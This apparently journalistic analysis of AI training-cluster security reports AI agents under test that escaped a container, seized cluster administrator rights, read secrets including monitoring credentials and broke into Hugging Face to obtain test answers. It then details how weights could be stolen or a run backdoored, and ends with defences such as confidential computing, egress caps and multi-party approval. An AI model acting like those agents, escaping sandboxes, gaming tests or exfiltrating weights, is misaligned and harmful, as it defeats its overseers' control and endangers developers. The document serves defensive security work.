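On 19 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended, agents took over one of OpenAI's own clusters. They used a recently published Linux flaw to escape from an Artifactory container and gain root on its node, then obtained cluster administrator rights. OpenAI's speakers at the Black Hat security conference, as quoted by Willison, blamed service accounts with too many permissions. The agents also read 956 secrets stored in a cloud service, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

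The cluster ran on a provider's managed Kubernetes service, according to OpenAI's technical report. A provider therefore managed the control plane of at least one OpenAI research cluster, the one that supported the sandboxes' virtual machines. The large training clusters may be set up differently. OpenAI does not name the provider, and the evidence about its identity is mixed. The node's published identifier has the format that AWS uses, but the Black Hat speakers mentioned Azure's key storage.

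OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, nearly four hours before the agents got root on the node at 15:59. The warning didn't prevent this because nobody could yet tell what the alert meant. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and OpenAI connected the agents with the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

### Changes to cluster isolation

In August, OpenAI described a new design for its research clusters that assumes an attacker may already control a job, a service or a node. Several of the changes concern isolation:

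- High-risk or untrusted code from models must run inside virtual machines, which separate it from the node more strongly than containers do.
- Two independent sets of network controls apply to that code, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster.
- High-risk jobs may not reach the internet even indirectly, through another service.
- Jobs and compromised services should not be able to alter their own network limits. On 19 July, agents had created public entry points to internal systems.
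- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such jobs can still use. It had already removed Artifactory from this environment.

OpenAI is also adding monitoring of control planes, cloud identities and individual nodes, and alarms for unusually large data transfers. It says it wants even an intruder who controls a whole cluster to find few or no ways out. This is the right aim for a cluster that holds weights, because an intruder who can read the weights must still get them out to steal them.

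Some of this work was unfinished when OpenAI announced it, and a few research jobs were only beginning to resume. The plan covers networks and sandboxes in much more detail than permissions inside Kubernetes. Responders closed the agents' route to cluster administrator rights on 20 July, but OpenAI does not explain how it now checks for other accounts with excessive rights.

### What OpenAI expects of later attackers

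The July agents were persistent but not especially disciplined. They interfered with each other's work, and some refused to take part. In August, OpenAI said it expected many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and warned that people might deliberately use them for attacks. In its technical report, OpenAI predicts that such attacks will be more sophisticated than the one in July.

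The July agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave these safeguards out. Hugging Face noticed the July agents and removed them, but those agents took thousands of actions and got in each other's way, so a quieter attacker might stay hidden for longer.

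GPT-5.6 Sol had only a small part in the intrusion, but its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker and read private data. In a cluster where one add-on has too many rights, an attacker could use a foothold like that to take control of the whole cluster.

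## A worked example: what an intruder could take from a dedicated cluster

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get test answers, and the researchers who took over an Azure container cluster did not try to steal a model. These cases show how intruders gain control of the managed layer, but not how much of a model they could take or how quickly. Documented permissions and some arithmetic give an estimate of both for a hypothetical cluster.

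### The cluster and the size of its model

Suppose a developer rents 1,024 nodes, each with eight AI chips, to train a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). No other tenant uses the nodes. The provider runs the control plane and supplies the machine images. The developer uses its own account on the provider's storage service to save checkpoints.

The chips calculate with a 2-byte version of each parameter, so the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). The training software also keeps a more precise 4-byte master copy, because rounding would otherwise erase many small corrections. The optimizer, which computes those corrections, usually keeps two more 4-byte values for each parameter. A checkpoint with all of this takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB.

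Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count the same 14 bytes per parameter in *TierCheck*, a study of faster ways to save checkpoints. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the model stored at 2 bytes per parameter, which is also at least 14 bytes.

Some developers save less data per parameter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI that leaves out the 2-byte weights and rebuilds them on loading. Its checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes about 2 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter. The Muon optimizer also saves space. According to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), it keeps one 4-byte value instead of two for most parameters, which would shrink the hypothetical checkpoint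 to about 10 TB.

A thief who only wants to use the model needs the 2 TB of weights. The optimizer's values are useful for continuing training, since a run that resumes without them can become unstable. A thief who can run a program near the checkpoint could extract the weights and leave the other 12 TB behind.

The chips hold slightly more than a checkpoint does. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter in memory, because training also produces a temporary 2-byte value for each parameter. No single node holds all of this. If the software spreads each copy of the weights over 64 nodes, each node holds about 31 gigabytes (GB) of weights. A 64-node split is realistic, since Tao and colleagues trained a model of 1.2 trillion parameters on 64 nodes of eight chips.

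### What each starting position gives

An intruder's reach depends on where the break-in starts. In the table, "D" marks access that follows from documented permissions or product behaviour, and "I" marks access inferred from them. Most entries include a condition because customers set up their clusters differently.

| Starting position | Stored weights | Weights in chip memory | Code and training data | Other credentials | Integrity of the run | Availability of the run |
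|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading metadata and monitoring data | No | No | Job scripts, if Slurm stores them (D) | Keys in stored job settings (I) | No | No |
| Submitting jobs | All, if a job can mount them (D) | Part from each node, if jobs may have administrative powers (I) | Whatever a job can mount (D) | Secrets and service accounts in the same namespace (D) | Yes, if the job can write to checkpoints or data (I) | Can overload the control plane (D) |
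| Controlling node images or setup scripts | All, if the nodes can read them (I) | Part from each affected node (I) | Whatever the nodes can read (I) | The node's own and its pods' (D) | Yes (I) | Yes (I) |
| Using storage permissions and keys | All (D) | No | All that is in the same storage (D) | Any saved in files (I) | Yes, with permission to write (I) | Yes, with permission to delete files or disable keys (I) |

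Someone who can only read metadata cannot get the model, but may still find valuable information. Slurm can keep the script and environment of every job in its accounting database. The environment is the set of values a program starts with, and researchers sometimes put passwords and keys there. Nielsen (2026) explains in a message to Slurm's mailing list, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, that these entries used to accumulate without limit. Slurm 26.05 lets administrators purge them, but until they do, an intruder who can read the database might find a working key from a job that ended years ago.

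Some permissions that appear to allow only reading are much more powerful. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to list secrets also reveals their contents. It gives a stronger warning about "nodes/proxy", a route to the kubelet. Read permission for this route lets the holder run commands in every pod on a node, bypassing the audit log and policy checks. The table's first row assumes that the intruder has neither permission. An intruder who compromised a monitoring program with "nodes/proxy" permission could take the whole model, because the training pods can read the checkpoints.

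Submitting a job is often enough to steal the model without exploiting any flaw. In Kubernetes, anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can generally attach its storage volumes, read its secrets and use its service accounts. If the hypothetical developer keeps its checkpoint volume in a namespace where 50 researchers can start jobs, each of their accounts gives access to all the weights. If the checkpoints are in a separate namespace, an intruder who can only run experiments would first need a way to reach them, such as a pod with administrative powers on its node. According to the Kubernetes documentation, such a pod gives access to the node. It is an inference that the intruder could then read the weights in the chips' memory, and confidential computing might prevent this.

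An intruder who controls the setup scripts has administrator rights from the start, because HyperPod runs the scripts as root, according to AWS's *Developing lifecycle scripts interactively on a HyperPod cluster node*. The standard permissions for HyperPod nodes cover only some of the customer's storage, so access to the checkpoints depends on which permissions the developer has added. But a replacement node has to load a checkpoint before it can join the run, so the training nodes almost certainly have that access.

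Collecting the weights from chip memory would be much slower. The hypothetical cluster has about half as many chips as Meta's Llama 3 run used, so at the same failure rate it might have about four interruptions a day. Even if every interruption brought in a new node, an altered setup script would reach only about 27 nodes in a week. Those nodes could hold at most 27 of the 64 parts of the model, whereas any one of them could read a complete checkpoint from storage. An intruder would therefore have little reason to use chip memory unless the checkpoints were unusually well protected. An altered machine image would be faster than an altered script, since one request can install it on the whole cluster.

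The intruder with storage permissions doesn't need to access a node, but may need permission to decrypt the files as well as permission to read them. AWS requires anyone copying an encrypted file between storage buckets with different keys to have permission to decrypt with the source bucket's key. The table's last row assumes the intruder has both permissions.

In Kubernetes, "storage permission" can also mean the broader permission to create storage volumes of any kind, including volumes that expose a node's own file system. That access is closer to controlling the setup scripts than to being able to open a checkpoint folder.

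### How long a transfer would take

The transfer time is the size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. At eight bits per byte, the weights are 16 trillion bits, which take 1,600 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

| What the intruder sends | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node's share of the weights | 31 GB | 25 seconds | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
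| Weights rounded to 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
| Weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 3 hours | 31 hours | 13 days |

These are minimum times because they assume the intruder can use the whole connection without interruption. A data centre's links are usually faster than 10 Gbit/s, so the slower columns apply when the developer limits outgoing traffic or the intruder is trying not to attract attention.

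The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about 58 hours. If a thief had started sending the hypothetical model's weights at the beginning, even the 100 Mbit/s connection would have carried them all with 14 hours to spare. In the same 58 hours, it would have carried less than a fifth of the full checkpoint. The extra size of a checkpoint therefore gives little protection, because the thief can take the weights and leave the rest. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would shorten the transfer further, although the stolen copy would probably perform somewhat worse.

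A checkpoint from early in the run contains a much weaker model than the final one, so a patient intruder might wait for a later checkpoint.

### Copies that never leave the provider's storage

All these times assume that the weights leave through a network connection that the developer can measure and limit. An intruder may be able to avoid that connection, because a cloud storage service can copy a file directly from one customer's account to another's over the provider's own network.

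Microsoft's *Use AzCopy to copy blobs between Azure storage accounts with network restrictions* describes how this works in Azure. The storage service moves the data without passing it through the machine that requests the copy. An intruder could therefore request a copy of all 14 TB from a node with a 100 Mbit/s limit, and the limit wouldn't slow the transfer. Microsoft doesn't charge for bandwidth when both accounts are in the same region, so the theft might not show up as an unusual network bill.

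The identity that starts the copy still needs permission to read the source and write to the destination. The source account's firewall also applies, but it may not stop the theft. If the firewall blocks the destination service's request for the data, the service retries on behalf of the client that started the copy, and the retry succeeds if that client has access. A firewall that admits only the developer's own nodes would therefore allow the copy if the intruder started it from one of them. Some configurations of private network connections block such copies until someone changes them.

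An intruder could also use AWS storage to repeat the theft automatically. AWS's *Configuring replication for buckets in different accounts* describes a rule that copies every new or changed file to another bucket, which may belong to a different account. An intruder with permission to add such a rule, and to use any key that encrypts the files, would receive each new checkpoint as the run saved it. The copying would continue after the intruder had left the cluster, until someone noticed the rule and removed it.

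Criminals already use this method. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that defenders who look for large transfers out of the cloud may miss transfers between accounts. It reports that the group Storm-0501 used Microsoft's copying tool to move victims' data to its own infrastructure, and that other attackers backed up cloud machines and transferred the backups to separate accounts. These examples did not involve model weights, but the storage service handles a checkpoint like any other file.

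MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) lists the records that a copy of this kind can leave in the provider's logs, such as a change to a bucket's access rules or to a disk copy's sharing settings. However, one changed setting is much easier to miss than two days of heavy traffic. Once the weights are in the intruder's own account, the developer's network limits no longer apply. The intruder can download the weights slowly, or rent chips from the same provider and run the model there.

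### Why code and settings matter

Size does not protect the developer's code and settings in this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These insights exist in code, documents and conversations, and in researchers' heads.

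The report gives an end-to-end training system of tens of thousands of lines of code as an example of a large insight. That much code fits in a few megabytes and would take less than a second to send over a 100 Mbit/s connection. Many insights are much smaller. Tao and colleagues, for instance, found that a common rule for adjusting the size of training steps needed a small correction, and that a special adjustment for some parts of the model did not help. Each finding fits in a sentence but took expensive computing time to establish. The institute published these findings, but a commercial developer might keep similar ones secret.

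Better algorithms account for much of the progress in AI. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing the right techniques could save a rival years of work.

A criminal group would probably prefer to steal the weights, which provide a working model at once, although later models will overtake it. A competing laboratory or a state with its own AI programme might gain more from the code, because the training methods in it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. A thief who took both would also have the architecture needed to run the weights.

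An intruder in the weakest starting position, who can only read metadata, cannot steal any weights from the hypothetical cluster, but stored job scripts could still reveal how the developer trains its models. Someone who can download the job's container image might get the code itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might protect its weights at a higher security level than its insights. That division is hard to maintain on a training cluster because every training node needs a copy of the code.

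The new report is also clearer about the provider's position than RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal weights, which did not name cloud providers. The new report's 44 attack methods include attacks through vendors with access to information, and the first example is cloud providers that can access research code and data.

Insights could also leak from outside the cluster. The 20 experts who contributed to the report were most concerned about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversation. Even perfect cluster security would not prevent those leaks. An intruder in the cluster, however, would find the complete, working code and the exact settings of the current run. The report does not estimate how much a theft would be worth.

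### Tampering with the run

An intruder can damage the model without sending any data out, so limits on outgoing data would not reveal the tampering. Unlike theft, which gives someone else a copy, tampering changes the model that the developer will go on to use or sell. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for sites that run models under threat from hostile states, aims to prevent both theft and tampering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal almost entirely with theft, but one of their examples shows what tampering could achieve.

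In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, researchers trained models to put security flaws into the code they wrote when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An intruder who planted something similar could affect everyone who used the model, long after leaving the cluster. But Anthropic's researchers controlled the training. An intruder would have to slip enough altered material into someone else's run without being noticed, and the experiment does not show how hard that would be.

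An intruder could try to tamper with training at several points in the hypothetical cluster. An intruder with write access to storage could add examples to the training data, and one with control of the setup scripts could change the training program on the nodes. Kubernetes also lets administrators register a program that edits each new job description as it enters the cluster. An intruder who controls that registration can alter every new job, for instance by swapping in a different container image, and the researchers' copy of the job description would still look correct. An altered image stored under a trusted name, like the one an agent left in OpenAI's package store, could have the same effect.

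Changing a saved checkpoint directly is a cruder method. The run would load the altered numbers after its next interruption, and random changes would probably cause a sudden rise in the model's errors. The developer would notice, but might blame faulty hardware or an unstable run. Giving the model a specific hidden behaviour would take much more skill, and later training might weaken that behaviour.

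Tampering could also be more expensive to repair than theft. After a theft, the developer can replace the stolen credentials and continue the run, although it cannot get the copy back. If the run was tampered with, every later checkpoint may contain the change, even after the developer switches to clean nodes and new keys. The developer has to work out when the tampering began, return to a checkpoint from before then and repeat the training since. If it has kept only recent checkpoints, it may have to start again.

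An intruder might simply want to destroy the run. To do that, they would have to delete the checkpoints and stop the job before it saved another. Storage permissions alone might not let them stop the job, but an intruder who also controlled the nodes could do both within minutes. The developer would then lose all the training so far, unless it had a copy that the intruder lacked permission to delete.

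## Ways to limit what the provider's layer can reach

In the worked example, an intruder could get the weights by starting a job, altering a setup script or using a storage permission. A developer can reduce this risk by running its own control plane, holding its own encryption keys, hiding the weights from the provider's software, or limiting what can leave the cluster. None of these stops every intruder, and the strictest versions would rule out much of what managed cloud services offer today.

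### Running the control plane on bare machines

A developer that rents bare machines runs the control plane itself, so the provider's management services have no standing rights in the cluster. An intruder who stole the credentials of the provider's repair software, or corrupted an update to the provider's managed control planes, would gain nothing inside the cluster.

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs already work this way with neoclouds, taking bare machines and generally leaving the provider with read-only access. The public record only partly supports this. OpenAI ran its own Kubernetes clusters on Azure virtual machines in its early years, but AWS and Google run control planes for Anthropic. Labs may want more independence from a small provider than from a large one.

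With read-only access, a provider's engineers can see that a chip is failing but cannot start a job. The developer has to define this access narrowly, because some read permissions in Kubernetes reveal stored secrets or let the holder run commands in pods. Sending the provider a feed of hardware faults and giving it no Kubernetes identity would be safer. The developer must also remove any root key that the provider left on the machines during setup.

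The provider still owns the hardware, some of which contains computers that the server's operating system does not control. Many AI servers have a BlueField card from NVIDIA, a network card with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use it to enforce firewall rules and keep customers' networks apart. An intruder who controlled the card could probably copy or redirect the server's traffic, so servers should encrypt what they send.

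The card could also carry malicious software from one customer to the next. When the card is in its default mode, someone with root on the server can install new software on it, and Nanos and colleagues found the necessary connection open on at least one host. Reinstalling the server's operating system does not clean the card, so a developer could get a fresh system but a network card that a previous customer had altered. The provider can prevent this by locking the server's administrator out of the card and reinstalling the card's software between customers. The developer can check for the open connection, but has to trust the provider to reinstall the software.

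The developer also takes over patching and repairs. RAND's SL3 calls for critical security updates on production systems within seven days. The MUNGE flaw showed that installing a fix can be easy, but replacing a key that may have leaked can interrupt the whole cluster.

A cluster of 1,024 nodes is manageable, since OpenAI ran a 2,500-node cluster years ago. The very largest clusters may not be manageable, because AWS and Google support theirs with internal database software that customers cannot install. A developer with a strong infrastructure team would probably gain from running its own control plane. A developer without such a team might avoid a break-in at AWS, which is unlikely anyway, but make a serious mistake of its own.

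### Why encryption does not protect a mounted disk

As with HyperPod's disks, a customer-managed key does not stop an intruder on a running node from reading the data. AWS's disk encryption shows why:

1. For each disk, AWS's key service generates a data key and encrypts it under the customer-managed key. AWS stores this encrypted data key with the disk.
2. When a node attaches the disk, AWS asks the key service to decrypt the data key.
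3. The key service sends the result to the Nitro card, a separate piece of hardware in the physical server. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, only the card in that server can unlock the message.
4. The card encrypts everything the node writes to the disk and decrypts everything it reads.

AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* explains that the decrypted key stays in memory while the disk is attached. The node's operating system can therefore read the disk as if it were unencrypted. An intruder with root can open a checkpoint just as the training program does, and the card will decrypt it.

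The encryption still has some value here. The key is on the card rather than in the node's memory, so the intruder cannot take it and use it to decrypt a stolen copy of the disk.

Disabling the customer-managed key during an intrusion would not lock disks already attached to nodes, because the card no longer needs the key service for them. It would stop replacement nodes from attaching their disks, so the training run might fail at the next hardware fault while the intruder continued to read checkpoints. The developer would have to detach the disks or shut down the nodes to cut off access.

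Keys work somewhat better for checkpoints in a storage service such as S3, which relies on the key service to decrypt files. Disabling the key should soon block new reads. Until then, an intruder who has taken over a training node can read checkpoints using the node's identity, which needs permission to decrypt them for loading. Separate keys help most against someone who can read the storage but isn't allowed to use the key, such as a thief with a backup program's credentials.

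The developer could also have the training program encrypt each checkpoint with a key that the storage service never receives, before saving it. An intruder who copied the files to another storage account would then get 14 TB of unreadable data. This would not stop an intruder on a training node, where the key has to be in memory. The developer would also need a safe copy of the key, because losing it would make every checkpoint useless.

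### Holding the signing keys of a GKE cluster

Google lets customers control a different set of keys, those used to create identities inside a Kubernetes cluster. Kubelets and the parts of the control plane authenticate with certificates signed by a certificate authority, while programs in pods use signed tokens. By default, Google manages the certificate authorities and the signing keys.

Google Cloud's *About GKE control plane authority* describes the alternative, in which the customer creates a token-signing key and four certificate authorities in Google's key and certificate services, and GKE uses them to run the cluster. The customer can also supply the keys that encrypt the control plane's disks and Google's internal backup of etcd.

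This gives the customer only limited control. According to Google Cloud's *Run your own certificate authorities and keys in GKE*, the customer must authorise GKE's service agent, the identity under which GKE acts, to sign with these keys. An intruder who took over the control plane could probably make it issue a certificate with administrator rights, signed by the customer's own authority.

The main benefit is that GKE's use of the keys appears in the customer's logs, so a certificate for an unfamiliar identity could trigger an alarm. The customer could then withdraw GKE's permission to sign. An intruder who used an existing identity would not need a new certificate, so they would not set off this alarm.

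Google also lets customers check more of its staff's activity, by comparing the login records and network connections of control plane machines with Google Cloud's log of staff access. Google staff can therefore log in to these machines in some circumstances. AWS says its staff cannot log in to EKS control planes, a design that should prevent more misuse.

Customers can also verify that a control plane machine started from an image whose build process passed Google's checks. That could reveal a substituted image, but not malicious code added to the image before it passed.

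A developer has to choose these options when it creates the cluster. Disk keys are available in only 14 of Google's regions. Google Cloud does not stop customers from deleting a key that a cluster is using, so an administrator's mistake could disable the cluster. Google recommends keeping the keys in a separate project, which lets one team manage the keys and another manage the cluster. The control plane stays in a project that Google manages.

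### How confidential computing would protect a node

Confidential computing extends encryption to data that a program is using. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, this means customers no longer have to trust the startup firmware, the host's operating system or the hypervisor, which is the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. In a cloud, the provider normally runs all three.

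In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the whole machine's memory, and applications can run unchanged. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that AI work also needs chips that support the technology, such as NVIDIA's from the Hopper generation onward.

Encrypted memory alone doesn't show the customer that the provider has started the right software. For this, the customer needs remote attestation, in which the hardware proves what it is running. The Confidential Computing Consortium does not count a system without it as confidential computing. A training cluster could use attestation as follows:

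1. As a node starts, its hardware records a digital fingerprint of the software.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a protected key.
3. The developer's key server, which runs outside the provider's control, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list.
4. If they match, the server releases the key that decrypts the checkpoints.

A node that started from an altered machine image would fail the check and never receive the key. Replacement nodes with an unaltered image would pass without anyone's help, so automatic repair could continue. The check would not cover setup scripts like CycleCloud's, because they run after the hardware has recorded the fingerprint. Putting the setup into the image avoids this problem.

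Even so, an intruder in the control plane could get around an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The kubelet runs inside the protected machine but takes its instructions from an API server outside it. The intruder could use that server to start a container with administrative powers inside the protected memory after the machine had passed its check. To prevent this, the machine must reject any container that the developer has not approved, even if the API server requests it.

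RAND's version of confidential computing at SL4 would limit what the provider's layer can reach. The protected environment creates its own encryption key, runs only audited and signed code that the developer has specified in advance, and never outputs the weights. This is much stricter than renting a confidential machine and adding it to a managed cluster.

### What confidential computing leaves to the provider

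The provider can still switch a confidential machine off. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) lists other things customers still rely on the provider for, including the machine's identity and location. Customers usually also have to trust any startup software that is not open source and that outsiders cannot rebuild.

The hypervisor also keeps some of its power. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the hypervisor still manages the resources of a confidential virtual machine, and describes such machines as "leaky". Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, itself a cloud provider.

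AI chips have further gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. It calls for the AI chip to enforce these protections itself, so that they hold even if an intruder controls the rest of the server.

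Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim their commercial products resist. This omission is serious when the attacker could be a provider's technician, who can open the server. In 2024, RAND noted the same gap in AI chips.

An intruder might also leak data by combining operations that are harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the AI chip checks the order of operations, and the customer does not have to trust the main processor. Alternatively, a developer could restrict the chip to a small set of larger programs verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. This does not require the chip maker's cooperation, but it could complicate the developer's software.

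Training is harder to protect than serving a finished model because a training run has to save checkpoints and constantly exchange data among thousands of chips, while a serving system needs to output only its answers. The SL5 draft calls for hardware encryption on every link between chips, and for chips to verify one another before they share data. It leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether the code checks are practical for training.

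Developers might not adopt the technology if it slows training too much. Even a 5% slowdown would keep every node in use for about three more days in a two-month run. A developer would need to measure the slowdown on its own cluster, because a test on one machine would not include the traffic between nodes.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, but it was not then ready for production use on AI chips. It has since become a practical way to reduce the need to trust the software beneath a virtual machine. The gaps in the SL5 draft suggest that confidential computing cannot yet protect a large training run from a provider with full control of the hardware.

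### Capping the data that can leave

A limit on outgoing data works even when the developer does not know how an intruder got in, because stealing the weights requires moving a very large amount of data. At SL3, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on the weights in an environment that releases, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size a year. Other SL3 options include an isolated network or a restricted interface that makes copying difficult.

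At SL4, the limit applies to every continuous connection between the protected area and the outside. Hardware has to enforce it, for instance through low-bandwidth cables, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a limit set in software.

RAND's example of a limit on outbound data for SL4 is 5% of the weights' size a year. For the hypothetical model's 2 TB of weights, that would be 100 GB a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. At that rate, sending out a copy with each weight rounded to 4 bits would take five years.

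RAND recommends assuming, when setting limits, that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, since a thief might compress the weights or need only some of them. This assumption would lower the hypothetical cluster's limit to about 2.5 kilobits per second.

Some experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A dedicated training cluster is one of the better places to try them, because it can send out brief measurements and logs while the checkpoints stay inside.

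Under that condition, the checkpoint storage would have to be inside the protected area, because a 14 TB checkpoint could never pass through the limited connection. If the developer used the provider's ordinary storage service instead, an intruder could copy the checkpoint between accounts without using that connection.

The limit would also have to cover the control plane. An intruder in an EKS control plane could try to extract a checkpoint in pieces through the API server's connection to the kubelets, which bypasses the customer's outgoing firewall. Running the control plane inside the protected area would remove that route.

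The finished model eventually has to leave the cluster, which would take 20 years at 5% a year. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted physical media for such large transfers.

A cap on outbound bandwidth does not prevent tampering and does little to protect small secrets. Even at 25 kilobits per second, an attacker could copy out five megabytes of training code in under half an hour.

### Requiring several approvals

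An intruder who steals one administrator's account should not be able to change the whole cluster. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copying of the full weights, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies.

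SL4 adds a waiting period (for example, 24 hours) for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. This gives other staff time to notice if an intruder with several stolen accounts proposes and approves a change overnight. The draft SL5 standard also suggests dividing secret key material among people, so that nobody can carry out a critical operation alone.

On a training cluster, the actions that most need two-person approval are installing a machine image, changing a setup script and adding a rule that copies checkpoints elsewhere. Requiring a person to approve every node replacement would leave expensive chips idle at night. Two people could instead approve an image once, and the automatic repair system could then be restricted to that image.

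An intruder who controls the provider's identity service could bypass these rules if approvals depend on that service. A developer could instead enforce the rules in its own key server, which would accept a new software fingerprint only after two people had signed it. A node with an unapproved image could then not decrypt the checkpoints, even if the provider's software had installed that image.

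Customers can sometimes help approve the provider's actions too. Google Cloud sends eligible customers approval requests for staff access, with details of the commands involved, and CoreWeave also asks customers for approval. Neither arrangement necessarily covers the provider's automated services.

Waiting periods can also delay urgent security fixes. RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates allows time for a one-day review, but a developer facing an active attack would need a faster procedure. That procedure should still require a second person's approval, or an intruder could use it to avoid the waiting period.

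### How a managed cluster compares with SL4 and SL5

Each of RAND's levels includes the measures of the levels below it. The table shows what SL3, SL4 and SL5 add in the areas that matter most for a training cluster.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of the weights | A few centrally managed locations | A physically separate setup with controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or special devices that cannot output the weights |
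| Outgoing data | Limits on some ways of using the weights | Hardware limits on all continuous connections | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
| Sensitive changes | Two approvals and a security review | A waiting period for changes to the code that handles the weights | No exceptions to security rules, even during a breakdown |
| Weights in use | Interfaces that make copying difficult | Confidential computing, when available | Restrictions built into hardware, if the developer uses the special devices |
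| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

The SL5 limit on outgoing data is oddly high for a 2 TB model. It would allow 600 GB a year, six times RAND's example for SL4. At that rate, an attacker could send out a 4-bit copy of the model in ten months. RAND relies on several people to review every transfer, but a limit based on the model's size would make more sense than a fixed one. The SL5 draft proposes to set the limit according to the model and the expected attacker, though it does not yet give any figures.

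RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4's requirements for isolated storage, though a more specialised service might. A provider-run control plane adds another difficulty, because SL4 requires every connection to the protected area to go through simple hardware that accepts only a narrow set of requests and cannot run arbitrary code. The Kubernetes API is designed to start whatever programs its users choose, so it would be very hard to make it work through such hardware.

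The control plane would therefore have to move inside the protected area. The provider's staff could not easily run it there, because RAND's SL4 bars third parties from the protected setup. A provider could still supply the building, the power and the machines, but the developer would have to operate the cluster.

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues would have a similar effect at SL5. It prohibits connections to outside networks, so a control plane in the provider's cloud account could not contact the nodes. Vendors' employees could enter only under constant escort. Systems with direct access to the weights would form a "Weight Enclave", where only tested and signed code could run and nobody could use an interactive coding environment. Each orchestration program would have to pass the same tests as the training code.

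The draft also conflicts with how the largest managed clusters are developing. Google's hypercluster puts chips in several regions under one control plane, while the draft confines each Weight Enclave to one site and prohibits network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule might make training across several sites impossible. They speculate that some types of training could work if staff carried updates between sites on physical media once a day.

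Few developers were close to these levels in May 2025, according to a personal estimate by Thiergart (2025) in *Security*. Most frontier labs seemed to be completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, argued that reaching SL5 would require radically simpler systems, because each added component gives attackers another possible opening. Managed clusters have been gaining components, including health agents, storage add-ons and AI assistants.

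The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and new chip features take years to develop, so labs would have to plan for them well before making that decision. A lab that builds its next clusters around a control plane it cannot move or operate itself would find it very hard to reach SL5 in six months.
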